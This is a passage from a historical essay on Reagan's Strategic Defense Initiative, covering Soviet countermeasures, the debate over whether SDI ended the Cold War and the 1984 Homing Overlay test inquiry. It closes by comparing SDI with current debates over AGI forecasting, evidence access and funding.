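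In February 1987 several people urged Gorbachev to separate the issues. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Henry Kissinger and other American visitors to Moscow argued that the package made further progress impossible. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from exile, made a similar case at a forum in Moscow. The decisive argument came from Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, and was mainly about American politics. In a memorandum of February 25, Yakovlev wrote that if Gorbachev wanted a major treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still president, he first had to sign a separate one on intermediate-range missiles as soon as possible.

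The Politburo agreed on February 26, and Gorbachev announced the decision two days later. The minutes, which the National Security Archive has published, suggest that he was still worried about SDI. He complained that the Americans would drag out the talks and "win time for developing their SDI". He favored untying the package partly because he thought it would make the greatest impression on world opinion.

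Podvig thinks confidence in countermeasures played an important part in this change. Once engineers could offer specific, fairly cheap ways to get through a shield with mostly proven technology, Soviet leaders could accept cuts in their missiles without first getting limits on SDI. A January 1987 memorandum had already examined how Soviet forces would fare in four scenarios. In the most worrying one, both countries halved their arsenals and the United States then withdrew from every treaty. If the remaining Soviet missiles could still get through in that case, signing was much less risky.

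The order of events limits how far confidence in countermeasures can explain Gorbachev's decision to untie the package. The January memorandum came before the decision, but the government did not approve the countermeasure programs until that summer. Savranskaya and Blanton agree with other sources on when the decision was made, but put more weight on Yakovlev's political argument, growing trust between the two sides and the advice of scientists such as Velikhov. Confidence in countermeasures probably made the concession safer without being the reason Gorbachev made it that week.

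The concession was also smaller than it sounds, because SDI was a defense against missiles that could reach the United States, and an INF treaty would leave all of those in place. Gorbachev had a strong reason to want the treaty regardless of SDI, since it would remove the Pershing IIs, which he called a gun pressed to the Soviet Union's temple. Soviet commanders had planned A-135 partly to stop the Pershing IIs, so the treaty also took away some of that system's purpose.

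Soviet negotiators dropped their demands over SDI in stages. The American negotiator Edward Rowny recalled that in the fall of 1987 they again tried to tie progress on INF to American concessions on the ABM Treaty and SDI. They dropped the attempt, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington that December. In the separate talks on long-range missiles, which SDI might actually have threatened, the Soviets kept demanding limits on missile defense until 1989.

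## The later claim that the program helped end the Cold War

In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped demanding limits on missile defense as a condition for a treaty on long-range weapons. The Berlin Wall fell two months later, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Although the missile shield had never been built, SDI's supporters argued that it had helped to win the Cold War.

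People who say SDI helped end the Cold War can mean at least four things. SDI may have bankrupted the Soviet Union by making it spend to keep up. It may have forced Soviet negotiators into concessions. It may have convinced Soviet leaders that their country was falling behind and had to reform. Or it may have tricked them into wasting effort on copies of a system that was never going to work. Each would have left different evidence in budgets, treaties and meeting minutes, so one could be true and the others false.

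### Who made the claim, and when

McFarlane was an early proponent of this claim. Yonas, who had been SDI's chief scientist, cites a 1989 magazine profile as the source for McFarlane's description of SDI as a sting, which implies that Washington meant the Soviet Union to act on a false belief. Yonas told an interviewer that "there was no sting, there was no plan".

Reagan made his own case in a July 1991 newspaper article, which Lazzari (2008) quotes at length in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were already bankrupting themselves with weapons when SDI made them face the "awful truth" that they could not afford both a huge offensive arsenal and a defensive one. Gorbachev, in Reagan's account, then concluded that he had to reform at once. Reagan therefore mostly credited SDI with exposing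 a bankruptcy already under way, though people often remember him as saying that SDI caused it.

Others soon made stronger claims about SDI's effect on Soviet reform. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote in 1992 that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister during the Reagan years, argued in her 1993 memoirs that Reagan's refusal to trade SDI away at Reykjavik showed Soviet leaders they could not match American military technology. In 1994 Martin Malia, a historian of Russia, called SDI a main trigger of perestroika, Gorbachev's program of economic and political reform.

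For the claim about concessions, Lazzari cites Thomas Reed, a former Reagan adviser. Reed argued in a 2004 book that by the time of Reykjavik, the Soviets had decided that trying to match SDI was futile. On this view, they had no reasonable choice but to negotiate, and the 1987 treaty was close to a surrender.

Soviet witnesses disagree about whether SDI helped end the Cold War. Vladimir Lukin, who had chaired a foreign relations committee of the Soviet parliament, said of SDI and the wider American buildup, "You accelerated our catastrophe by about five years." Genrikh Trofimenko, a Russian specialist in international security, claimed that 99 percent of Russians believed Reagan's insistence on SDI had won the Cold War. But in 1993 the physicist Roald Sagdeev, who had advised Gorbachev, called the idea that SDI brought down the Soviet Union "nonsense", and Velikhov called it "a kind of a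 historic injustice".

Nearly all these people had a stake in the answer. Lukin's remark reached the public through McFarlane, who was claiming credit for SDI at the time. Velikhov and Sagdeev had told Soviet leaders that SDI was no great threat. Baklanov, the defense industry leader, said in 1999 that SDI was a myth and that Gorbachev had used it "as a pretext for getting us to surrender", but he had joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in 1991. Some of the testimony is wrong. V. Shlykov, a former official of Soviet military intelligence, said nobody had considered a practical response to SDI, although the government had approved a very large one in July 1985.

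### Soviet spending and the price of oil

If SDI had bankrupted the Soviet Union, Soviet military spending should have jumped after 1983, and officials should have complained about the cost before Gorbachev changed course. If the damage came from wasting money on copying the program, much of that money should have gone to space weapons and lasers that the Soviets would not otherwise have built.

Podvig found no such jump, since most of the projects in the Soviet response were older than SDI and the new ones rarely got beyond plans on paper. He also found that the efficiency of military spending first became a regular theme in the notes of the Communist Party's defense industry department in the second half of 1987, and a prominent one in 1988. By then Gorbachev had already separated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles from SDI, and the government had chosen its cheaper countermeasures.

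In August 1993 unnamed former Reagan officials told the New York Times that American deception about SDI had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. If they were right and the total was $50 billion over ten years, the response to SDI would have taken less than 2.5 percent of Soviet military spending, which American estimates of the mid-1980s put at well over $200 billion a year. That would have been wasteful, but it could not have bankrupted the Soviet Union.

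The Soviet Union spent heavily on exotic weapons, but it began doing so before SDI. The case for wasteful copying looks stronger if it includes Energia and Buran, which Yonas's sources say cost 16.5 billion rubles and involved 1,200 industrial sites. But Buran was a copy of the American space shuttle, and work on it began in the 1970s. General M. A. Gareev said in 1998 that the Soviet Union had spent "tens of times more resources" than the Americans on programs such as the X-ray laser, but he also dated a successful Soviet test of that laser to the 1970s.

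Lazzari judges that falling oil prices and Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol did more to cause the Soviet Union's economic turmoil than research into ways of defeating SDI. Oil was the country's main source of foreign currency, and its world price fell by about half in 1986. The campaign against alcohol had also cut the state's income from taxes on drink. Lazzari also says that Washington helped persuade Saudi Arabia to let the oil price drop. If so, American pressure did hurt the Soviet economy, but through oil diplomacy that would have worked just as well without SDI.

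Podvig's evidence has gaps. He relies heavily on Kataev's papers, which come from an office that served the defense industry and was very unlikely to propose moving money to civilian needs. The absence of such proposals before 1987 is therefore weak evidence about what worried Gorbachev. Podvig also focuses on hardware, which leaves out the salaries of people doing research that led nowhere. And if Soviet cost figures are too unreliable to prove that SDI was expensive for Moscow, they can't prove it was cheap either.

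Given these gaps, spending may have risen moderately, but a ruinous increase is unlikely because it would have produced more hardware than anyone has found. Like Podvig, the journalist Frances FitzGerald concluded that internal Soviet failures and Gorbachev's own choices, rather than SDI, ended the Cold War. Her history of SDI, *Way Out There in the Blue*, was published in 2000, before historians could use Kataev's papers.

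### What the Soviet Union conceded

If SDI had forced Soviet concessions, they should have come when the program was strongest and covered the long-range missiles it was meant to stop.

Reykjavik is the best evidence for this version. Gorbachev offered to halve his long-range forces if Reagan would keep SDI in the laboratory, so the program clearly had value as a bargaining chip. Shultz had seen that value beforehand and advised Reagan to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and let them think they had got the overcoat. In 2014 Shultz told Yonas that Gorbachev had been convinced the United States already had a successful technology. Podvig writes that there is no sign in the documents that Moscow ever considered trading missiles for limits on SDI, but the Reykjavik offer looks very much like such a trade. He thinks Gorbachev wanted the cuts anyway and needed the limits so that his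 military would accept them. On either reading, Reagan refused the trade, so the United States gained nothing from SDI as a bargaining chip.

In 1987 Gorbachev conceded a great deal and got no limits on SDI in return. He gave up the 100 intermediate-range missiles that the Soviet Union would have kept in Asia under the terms discussed at Reykjavik. He also gave up the SS-23, over the objections of his military, who pointed out that its range was only 400 kilometers and the treaty was supposed to start at 500. But SDI threatened none of these shorter-range missiles. In *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, Bateman (2023) draws on documents from the United States, Western Europe and the former Soviet Union and finds that pressure from SDI was not a significant factor in Gorbachev's decision to separate the missile treaty from SDI.

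The Soviets kept tying long-range missiles to SDI until 1989, and even then they reserved the right to leave any treaty if the United States put missile defenses in space. The two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, six months after Bush cut SDI back to a defense against limited attacks. The concessions that mattered most to the claim therefore came after the pressure from SDI had faded.

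### The timing of reform

Some evidence supports the idea that SDI made Soviet leaders feel behind. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, recalled a fear that American technology "had scored again". Bateman writes that Soviet officials also worried that, even if the shield failed, research on software and sensors might widen the gap between the two countries' conventional forces. Before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race.

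But the Soviet sense of decline was older than SDI. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered an intelligence operation to look for signs of an American surprise attack, because he already believed the balance was moving against the Soviet Union. When Gorbachev took office in March 1985, his main concern was the economy, and the government didn't approve its first large response to SDI until four months later. The political scientist Celeste Wallander found no evidence that his economic reforms depended on arms agreements, and Sagdeev put SDI's influence on reform at "absolute zero".

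Lazzari concludes that SDI was a secondary factor in the end of the Cold War. He makes the fair point that Gorbachev acted on his belief that a race in space would wreck his reforms, whether or not the Soviet economy could have sustained one. SDI gave Gorbachev one more reason to want calm abroad, along with the American missiles in Europe, the state of the economy and politics at home. But Lazzari thinks Gorbachev would most likely have sought an end to the Cold War without it.

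His conclusion depends partly on dating the end of the Cold War to the signing of the INF Treaty in December 1987. Missile defense played an even smaller part in the revolutions of 1989 and the Soviet collapse, either of which could also mark the end. Still, the argument about reform fits the record better than the other three if it is limited to a claim about one motive among several.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

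In 1993 someone seemed to have identified an actual deception, which would strengthen the idea that SDI was a sting.

The Army began planning the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1976, well before SDI. Earlier American interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to destroy a target any other way. The Army wanted to show that an interceptor could use a heat-detecting infrared sensor to find a warhead in space and then steer into it.

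The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army history, describes how the test worked. A rocket from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California carried a dummy warhead toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, 4,500 miles away. The interceptor crew waited for radar to pick up the target and launched about 20 minutes into its flight. Above the atmosphere, computers on the interceptor predicted the target's position and pointed the cooled infrared sensor at it. The computers then refined the course and selected the target from the objects in view. Just before impact, the 2,600-pound vehicle opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes to improve its chances of a hit.

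The first three attempts, all in 1983, missed. On June 10, 1984, the fourth interceptor struck the target more than 100 nautical miles up, at a combined speed of over four miles a second. Amoretta Hoeber, an Army official, said, "We tried to hit a bullet with a bullet and it worked." Radar, optical sensors on Kwajalein and an instrumented aircraft recorded the target's destruction.

Nine years later, the New York Times reported that the hit was faked. Four former Reagan officials told the paper that the Pentagon had rigged the test as part of a program, approved by Weinberger, to feed the Soviets "half-truths and lies". One scientist said that a beacon on the target had guided the interceptor. The false results also reached Congress and helped SDI win more money. One officer said the deception program "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" but "was used improperly".

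The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that Aspin ordered an inquiry. Weinberger denied the charge. Army officials denied rigging anything but, according to Aviation Week (1993), acknowledged that people could have misread some of their actions.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* set out the technical case against the fraud allegation. The target carried a beacon only so that people on the ground could track it for safety, and the interceptor had no receiver for the signal. Daniel Graham, the head of High Frontier, added that homing on a radio signal would have required a different guidance system that worked perfectly the first time, and that many of the contractor's engineers would have had to join the fraud. Graham was a lobbyist for missile defense, but investigators could check whether the interceptor had a receiver.

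### What the General Accounting Office found in 1994

Senator David Pryor asked GAO to investigate, and its July 1994 report partly supported both sides. There had been a deception plan, in which the target carried an explosive charge so that a near miss would look like a hit from a distance. According to Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), the plan was meant to affect Soviet views of American missile defense, arms control negotiations and Soviet spending on countermeasures. It was in place for the first two flights, but the interceptors missed by too much to fool anyone, and the Defense Department dropped the plan before the third.

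GAO concluded from the test data and records that the interceptor did hit the target in the 1984 test, that the collision and not an explosive destroyed the target, and that the interceptor steered by its own infrared sensor. Some of the deception equipment was still on board but did not affect the result.

However, the Army had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. GAO thought this was reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would perform. It also found that the Army had not misrepresented the test. But the Pentagon had not told Congress about the enhanced target or the deception plan, and Pryor remained convinced that the enhancements were part of a pattern of deception.

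The test therefore proved that an interceptor could steer itself into a warhead, but gave much weaker evidence that it could find one that an enemy was trying to hide. The Army's history highlights GAO's finding that nobody had rigged the test with a beacon, but omits the explosive charge and the enhanced target.

The findings also weaken the claim that a faked test tricked the Soviet Union into spending money, because the Army never staged a false hit. The only interception that Soviet observers could have seen was genuine. GAO looked only at this experiment, so other deceptions may have worked, but the accusers had described this one in the most detail.

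### Deceiving a rival without deceiving Congress

It is hard to deceive only a foreign government with a public test, because Soviet analysts followed SDI partly through congressional hearings, budgets and newspapers. If the Army's explosive had gone off at the right moment, the Pentagon would have had to call a miss a hit in public, or let others do so, and Congress would have voted money on that basis. Officials could have secretly told a few trusted members the truth, but the rest would still have voted on a false result. GAO found that the Pentagon never informed Congress of the plan.

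The CIA ran another operation, Project Farewell, that fed false technical information to Soviet agents who were trying to acquire Western technology. Using a secret channel made it easier to mislead the Soviet government without also misleading Congress, which did not base its budgets on designs stolen by Soviet spies. Yonas suspects that material of this kind was the source of some of the alarming advice Gorbachev received about SDI, but he offers no document that connects them.

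Officials can exaggerate a program's results without planning to deceive a rival. In 1992 GAO charged that senior SDI officials had publicly overstated the results of four out of seven key flight experiments, Aviation Week (1992) reported, though the officials disputed most of this. Promoters who oversell a program to win money from the legislature will also be heard abroad, but any effect on the rival is a by-product.

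### When an oversold program moves a rival

SDI affected Soviet policy most between 1985 and 1986, and three conditions help to explain why.

Nobody could prove that SDI would fail. Velikhov's commission expected no prototypes of beam weapons before about 2000, yet he recalled in his memoirs that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990. Bateman adds that the vagueness of SDI's plans made Soviet officials more anxious, because they could not tell which of many technologies might succeed.

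The Soviet defense industry also stood to gain from alarm about SDI. Baklanov welcomed an arms race because he expected the Americans to waste enormous sums on the program while his own engineers built weapons to destroy its satellites.

Until 1987, Soviet leaders had not agreed on an affordable way to defeat a missile shield. Once engineers gave them one, SDI frightened them much less. At the Washington summit that December, Gorbachev said, "I think you're wasting money," but told Reagan to go ahead and deploy the system if he wanted to.

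None of these conditions requires the technology to work. A Soviet planner might think that an unanswered American shield would do a hundred times as much harm as a research program would cost, and that the program would prevent this harm. He should then start the program if he sees more than a 1 percent chance that the shield will work, so he can be 98 percent sure that SDI will fail and still spend the money. His spending shows what he fears and what he stands to lose, but it is almost no evidence that the Americans can build the shield.

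A rival's belief in a program, even if sincere, may not be independent evidence that the program works. Sagdeev said that the "Americans oversold SDI" and the "Russians overbought it". Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev's advisers told him the Americans thought a layered defense should let through at most 0.1 percent of attacking missiles. The Fletcher team had reached the same figure on paper for a defense with three layers. Anyone who cited Soviet alarm as proof of SDI's promise would therefore have been counting an American estimate twice.

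The claim that SDI was a sting also undercuts any defense of the technology. Anyone who praises the program as a brilliant bluff concedes that it could not do what Reagan promised. In *Shooting down the Star Wars myth*, Podvig objects that the popular story of SDI's victory still creates an illusion that missile defense can make the world more secure.

### Agreements lost and weapons provoked

SDI also had harmful strategic effects. Bateman calls the program the main obstacle to an agreement on long-range weapons in the 1980s, and Reagan left office without one. Lazzari, who thinks SDI did some good, believes the Cold War would probably have ended at Reykjavik, 14 months before the date he gives for its end, if Reagan had traded away SDI or Gorbachev had dropped his demand.

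Yonas thinks the larger loss was a chance to abolish nuclear weapons altogether. It is doubtful that this chance existed, because neither leader's government backed abolition. Senator Sam Nunn said such a deal would have been "the most painfully embarrassing example of American ineptitude in this century". The delay after Reykjavik also had a benefit, because the INF Treaty of 1987 removed more missiles than the terms discussed there would have.

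In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to limit weapons in space, and it did not return. They could have banned weapons that attack satellites in low orbits. They could also have banned weapons that neither side yet had, for attacking satellites in high orbits or striking the ground from space. Reagan would accept no limits on military activity in space because of how they would affect SDI. When officials discussed a ban on space-to-ground weapons in 1987, Weinberger argued that "we ought not to give up any flexibility now". Bateman doubts that a treaty would have prevented most of today's problems in space, but thinks it would have given governments a precedent to build on.

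SDI also helped Soviet weapons designers win arguments against their own diplomats. In 1989 and 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry tried several times to cancel IS-MU, the improved anti-satellite weapon, to strengthen its position in negotiations. The weapons industry saved it by arguing that the country would need it to destroy American missile defense satellites, or could use it as leverage. Podvig argues that if arms talks had failed, SDI would have set off a new arms race whether or not its technology worked. The Soviet Union could have deployed its anti-satellite weapons and improved missiles, which would have made the nuclear balance less stable.

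Some of the suspicion has lasted. Russian military publications still describe SDI as central to an American drive for superiority in space, and a 2022 RAND study that Bateman cites found that SDI was among the American military space programs Chinese defense writers mention most often.

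## The missile-defense precedent in the debate over AGI, 2023 to 2026

American critics of the arms industry remember SDI as a waste of money, and some have cited it as a warning since the Pentagon began buying AI weapons in earnest. William Hartung, a senior research fellow at the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, did so twice in 2024.

Hartung wrote in *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial* that the Pentagon has repeatedly pursued "miracle weapons" that cost too much and achieved too little. His examples include the "electronic battlefield" of sensors and computers in Vietnam, Reagan's missile shield, and the "revolution in military affairs" of the 1990s, the belief that precision weapons and better communications would give the United States a decisive edge. He and a co-author used much the same list in The New Republic's *A.I. Won’t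 Transform War. It’ll Only Make Venture Capitalists Richer* to criticize Replicator, a 2023 Pentagon plan to produce large numbers of cheap AI-driven weapons.

Each article mentions SDI in one clause, and neither explains why the shield failed. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, the research behind the second article, reviews past miracle weapons case by case but leaves out SDI. In Vietnam, General William Westmoreland thought the new electronics might change war as much as the helicopter had, but the North Vietnamese countered them with decoys such as fake bridges. In the 1991 Gulf War, contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Congress's auditors found that destroying a target took an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

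These cases support the claim that opponents find cheap ways around weapons, as they would have with SDI. The cases are much weaker evidence about AGI, which Hartung does not discuss. He doubts that AI will transform war soon, but an AI that fails to transform war might still do most office work.

The list is also a poor sample, because its entries were chosen to illustrate failure. The New Republic's version even begins with the nuclear weapons of the 1950s, which changed world politics more than any other weapon of the century. They are included only because the article also counts weapons "ill suited" to the wars the country actually fought. By that standard, AI could also change the world and still qualify for the list.

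Ukraine has been the hardest case for Hartung's side. The Quincy Institute argued in 2024 that missiles, artillery and armored vehicles mattered more there than AI, and it cited a Wall Street Journal finding that most small drones from American start-ups had failed in combat. A year later the political scientist James Fearon, who is no enthusiast, credited drones with helping Ukraine hold back Russian advances and helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Both accounts can be right, because the Quincy Institute noted that many of the drones in use were adapted from existing technology. Cheap drones of that kind could have changed the fighting even if expensive new ones failed.

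### The AI program that ran alongside SDI

Strategic Computing, the Pentagon's AI program from the same years as SDI, is a closer precedent for AGI. In *AI and National Security*, an interview with Hendrix (2021), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman called it "very similar to many of the things that are going on today." Suchman worked in the 1980s at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where she and her colleagues, notably the computer scientist Severo Ornstein, organized a group of computer professionals to oppose automating the command of nuclear weapons.

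In *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, Salisbury (2020) describes how the program failed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent more than $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. Its planners drew a pyramid with faster chips and new computer designs at the bottom, vision, speech and expert systems in the middle, and machine intelligence at the top. Each level was supposed to make the next one possible, so a late breakthrough near the bottom would delay everything above it.

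The technologies in the middle of the pyramid did not generalize. Engineers could build a vision system that helped a vehicle navigate, but they could not adapt it to work in a factory. Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, thought the goal of general-purpose AI had been too ambitious from the start and steered the program toward specific military uses. By 1990 the original AI goals had disappeared. Work on speech and language did better and made its way into commercial products.

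Salisbury traces some of the overselling to competition for money. Congress wanted concrete milestones before it would pay, and DARPA was asking for funds at the same time as SDI, which also promised a revolution. DARPA lost $47.5 million when Congress cut military research at the end of 1985. SDI had a stronger patron in Reagan, who exempted it from the automatic cuts that followed.

Strategic Computing belongs in a reference class for AGI ahead of SDI, because its promoters were trying to build something similar. But later progress has undercut the lesson drawn from its failure. Salisbury wrote in 2020 that more computing power had not solved the problem and that AI "simply did not scale up" from carefully defined settings. Since then, companies have trained single models with far more computing power, and those models converse, write software and prove theorems. DARPA's planners had the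 wrong methods and were decades early, but they were right that a lack of computing power was holding the field back. A skeptic in 1990 would have been right about the program but wrong to conclude that its goal was permanently out of reach.

### Suspicion of the promoters

Sen and Pradhan (2025), two scholars in India, use SDI to attack an AI project more directly. *Star Wars Syndrome* compares SDI with Stargate, the $500 billion plan for American data centers that President Trump announced in January 2025. They criticize SDI for undermining decades of arms control and expect Stargate to harden the rivalry with China in the same way. They do not argue that AGI is far off and, if anything, think the United States is acting too late to stay ahead.

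Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, argues without citing SDI that AGI is far off. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he first describes how different groups gain from talk of AGI. AI companies want investment and favor safety rules that would burden smaller competitors. Contractors and Pentagon buyers can promote weapons by warning that China might reach superintelligence first. Lindsay calls much of the resulting talk "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech that aims to persuade without regard for whether it is true.

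He is right about the incentives, and companies were using them before anyone in Washington worried about AGI. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would let China get ahead. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a complaint like Lindsay's, that the promise of imminent AGI skews policy debates on quite different subjects. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence (2025)* adds that doubts about whether AGI is feasible have done little to slow investment. But although the promoters' motive to exaggerate is a reason to ignore what they say, it doesn't change the test results.

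Lindsay also finds contradictions in the AGI literature. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. The book predicts that leaders will no longer be able to trust their best intelligence, and also that machines will kill with great precision and little uncertainty. In logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay thinks stories built on a contradiction can predict anything. But the two predictions are compatible, because a weapon can hit its target precisely even if its owner chose the wrong target. And even if the book did contradict itself, that would not show that engineers cannot build AGI.

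Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", partly because he defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in all areas, a far stricter standard than matching them across most cognitive tasks. His estimate also rests on John Haugeland's philosophical claim that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks that judgment, including the choice of goals and values in war, needs someone who cares about the outcome. That may be a good reason to keep people in command, but it is a weaker reason to expect AI to fail at tasks where an employer cares only about the result. Lindsay concedes that his essay is too short to defend the philosophy.

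### Reagan's shield as a test of what AGI could do

Fearon makes the most serious use of the precedent, but in answer to a different claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a conflict. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites him for the idea that better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defense and so undermine mutual assured destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson expects AI to exceed human cognition within a decade, and he expects an "immediate and total disruption" of war.

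Fearon replies in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He concedes as much as he can to the other side. He uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, and his argument does not depend much on when any of these systems arrive.

Fearon does refuse to play what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if people may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no policy could protect anyone and there is nothing to discuss. As an example, he supposes that AGI builds the missile shield Reagan wanted, though he is not sure that physics and engineering permit it. A nuclear power could still smuggle small bombs into the country ahead of time, perhaps by the routes that already carry drugs.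 Fearon says it "would really be something" if AGI could also detect all smuggling, as the argument would then require.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a country must destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons before launch or stop almost all of them afterward. Fearon thinks that AGI is unlikely to make either reliable, and that stopping them after launch is the harder of the two.

Both tasks are enormously complex. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment. It depends on thousands of sensors, missiles and people, and replacing the people with machines only adds hardware and software that can fail. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's argument that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one.

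The enemy also has many cheap ways to make the task harder. Its missiles can change course unpredictably and carry decoys. It can send bombs by sea, as with Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon. If AGI made the oceans transparent, countries could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no hostile navy could follow. A general can even pick a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, and an AGI with no information about the toss could not work out the result, however intelligent it was.

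Finally, nobody could rehearse a nuclear strike. Fearon contrasts it with a national air traffic system, which is also complex but runs every day. AGI might build better simulations of a nuclear war, but without a real one to compare them with, people could not tell whether its forecasts were better or badly misleading. Parnas had made the same objection to SDI's software, and the objection applies however clever the programmer is.

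By itself, SDI's failure shows only what engineers of the 1980s could not do, and AGI is assumed to be better at engineering than they were. The obstacles that apply to AGI as well are those that better engineering does not remove. The enemy can change its weapons after seeing the defense, and the defense cannot be fully tested before a war.

Fearon's case is weaker where the enemy has no time to adapt. He accepts that AGI could improve a first strike against today's nuclear forces, and that rushing to restore them would be costly and perhaps dangerous. His confidence depends largely on countries anticipating the threat and having the money and skill to respond, which is more plausible for Russia or China than for North Korea.

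### Long chains and backups

A defense that depends on many steps can fail often even if each step is reliable. Suppose a defense needs 1,000 steps to go right, each step works 99.9 percent of the time, and the steps fail independently. All 1,000 would succeed only about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1000).

If each step works 99.99 percent of the time, the chance that every step works rises to about 90 percent. At 99 percent, it falls to about 1 in 23,000. Planners therefore need to know how reliable each step is. To be 95 percent confident that a step works at least 99.9 percent of the time, engineers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. They can run that many on a valve or a radio link, but not on the task of telling warheads from decoys that they have never seen.

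Engineers usually deal with long chains by adding backups. If every step has an independent backup as reliable as the original, a step and its backup both fail only once in a million times, and the whole chain works 99.9 percent of the time. Airliners have far more than 1,000 parts and fly safely, partly because of such backups. So complexity alone does not show that a missile shield is impossible, and if Fearon's argument rested only on complexity, it would also imply that airliners cannot fly safely.

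Backups help much less if failures are related. If one failure in ten also disables the backup, the chain works only about 90 percent of the time. An enemy will also look for related failures, since a decoy that fools one sensor will fool an identical spare. Unlike a chain, a real defense can lose one interceptor out of hundreds and be only slightly worse. But it is hard to see how backups could help against a trick that none of the defenders has thought of.

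### SDI and AGI compared

Hartung is skeptical of AI weapons, Lindsay does not discuss SDI, and Fearon asks what AGI could do once it exists. None of them argues that AGI is distant because SDI failed. Anyone who wants to make that argument has to reconstruct it, and it can be no stronger than the similarity between the two cases.

| Point of comparison | SDI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the goal | Clear in Reagan's speech, then blurred by talk of deterrence, research and bargaining | No agreed definition |
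| Measured distance to it | Beam weapons fell short by factors of about 20 to a million | Scores are rising, but on no scale that shows the distance left |
| Possibility of testing | Parts only, never against a full attack | Constant use and many checkable tasks; judgment is harder to score |
| Opponent working against success | The Soviet Union | None for most civilian work; enemies and hackers in war and security |
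| Who controls the evidence | The Pentagon, through classification | The companies, through trade secrecy |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, about $30 billion | Mostly private investors, possibly trillions of dollars |
| Record of forecasts | Promised dates passed without a shield | Decades of early promises missed; most forecasts for 2025 and 2026 too low |

On the first two points, AGI claims are harder to check than SDI's were. Reagan never explained his vision of SDI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but anyone could see in 1993 that American cities were still exposed to missile attack. No similarly obvious fact would settle whether AGI had arrived. A company could correctly announce AGI under one definition while Lindsay correctly denied it under his.

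Measuring the distance to AGI is a deeper problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts AI benchmarks with a thermometer, on which each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. One more point on a benchmark may mean a tiny improvement or a huge one, so scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. In some fields, such as scientific discovery, even a model that succeeds only occasionally would be transformative.

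In 1987 the American Physical Society reported that a chemical laser needed about 20 times more power. There is no unit for measuring how far AI is from AGI, so skeptics cannot compile a table of shortfalls like the physicists', and enthusiasts cannot reliably extrapolate from past progress to the date of AGI.

The resemblance is closest in who controls the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)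 discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

SDIO had handled the physicists' study in much the same way, and its review introduced an error that made a laser look weaker than it was. METR did secure the right to report that the company had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. They can, however, try any model Anthropic has released, while nobody outside Livermore could try the X-ray laser.

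Funding for AI and SDI differs in both source and scale. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, asks whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of AI investment in five years. That is up to $1.8 trillion a year, compared with an average of about $3.4 billion a year for SDI. Even after adjusting for inflation, the ratio is well over 100 to 1.

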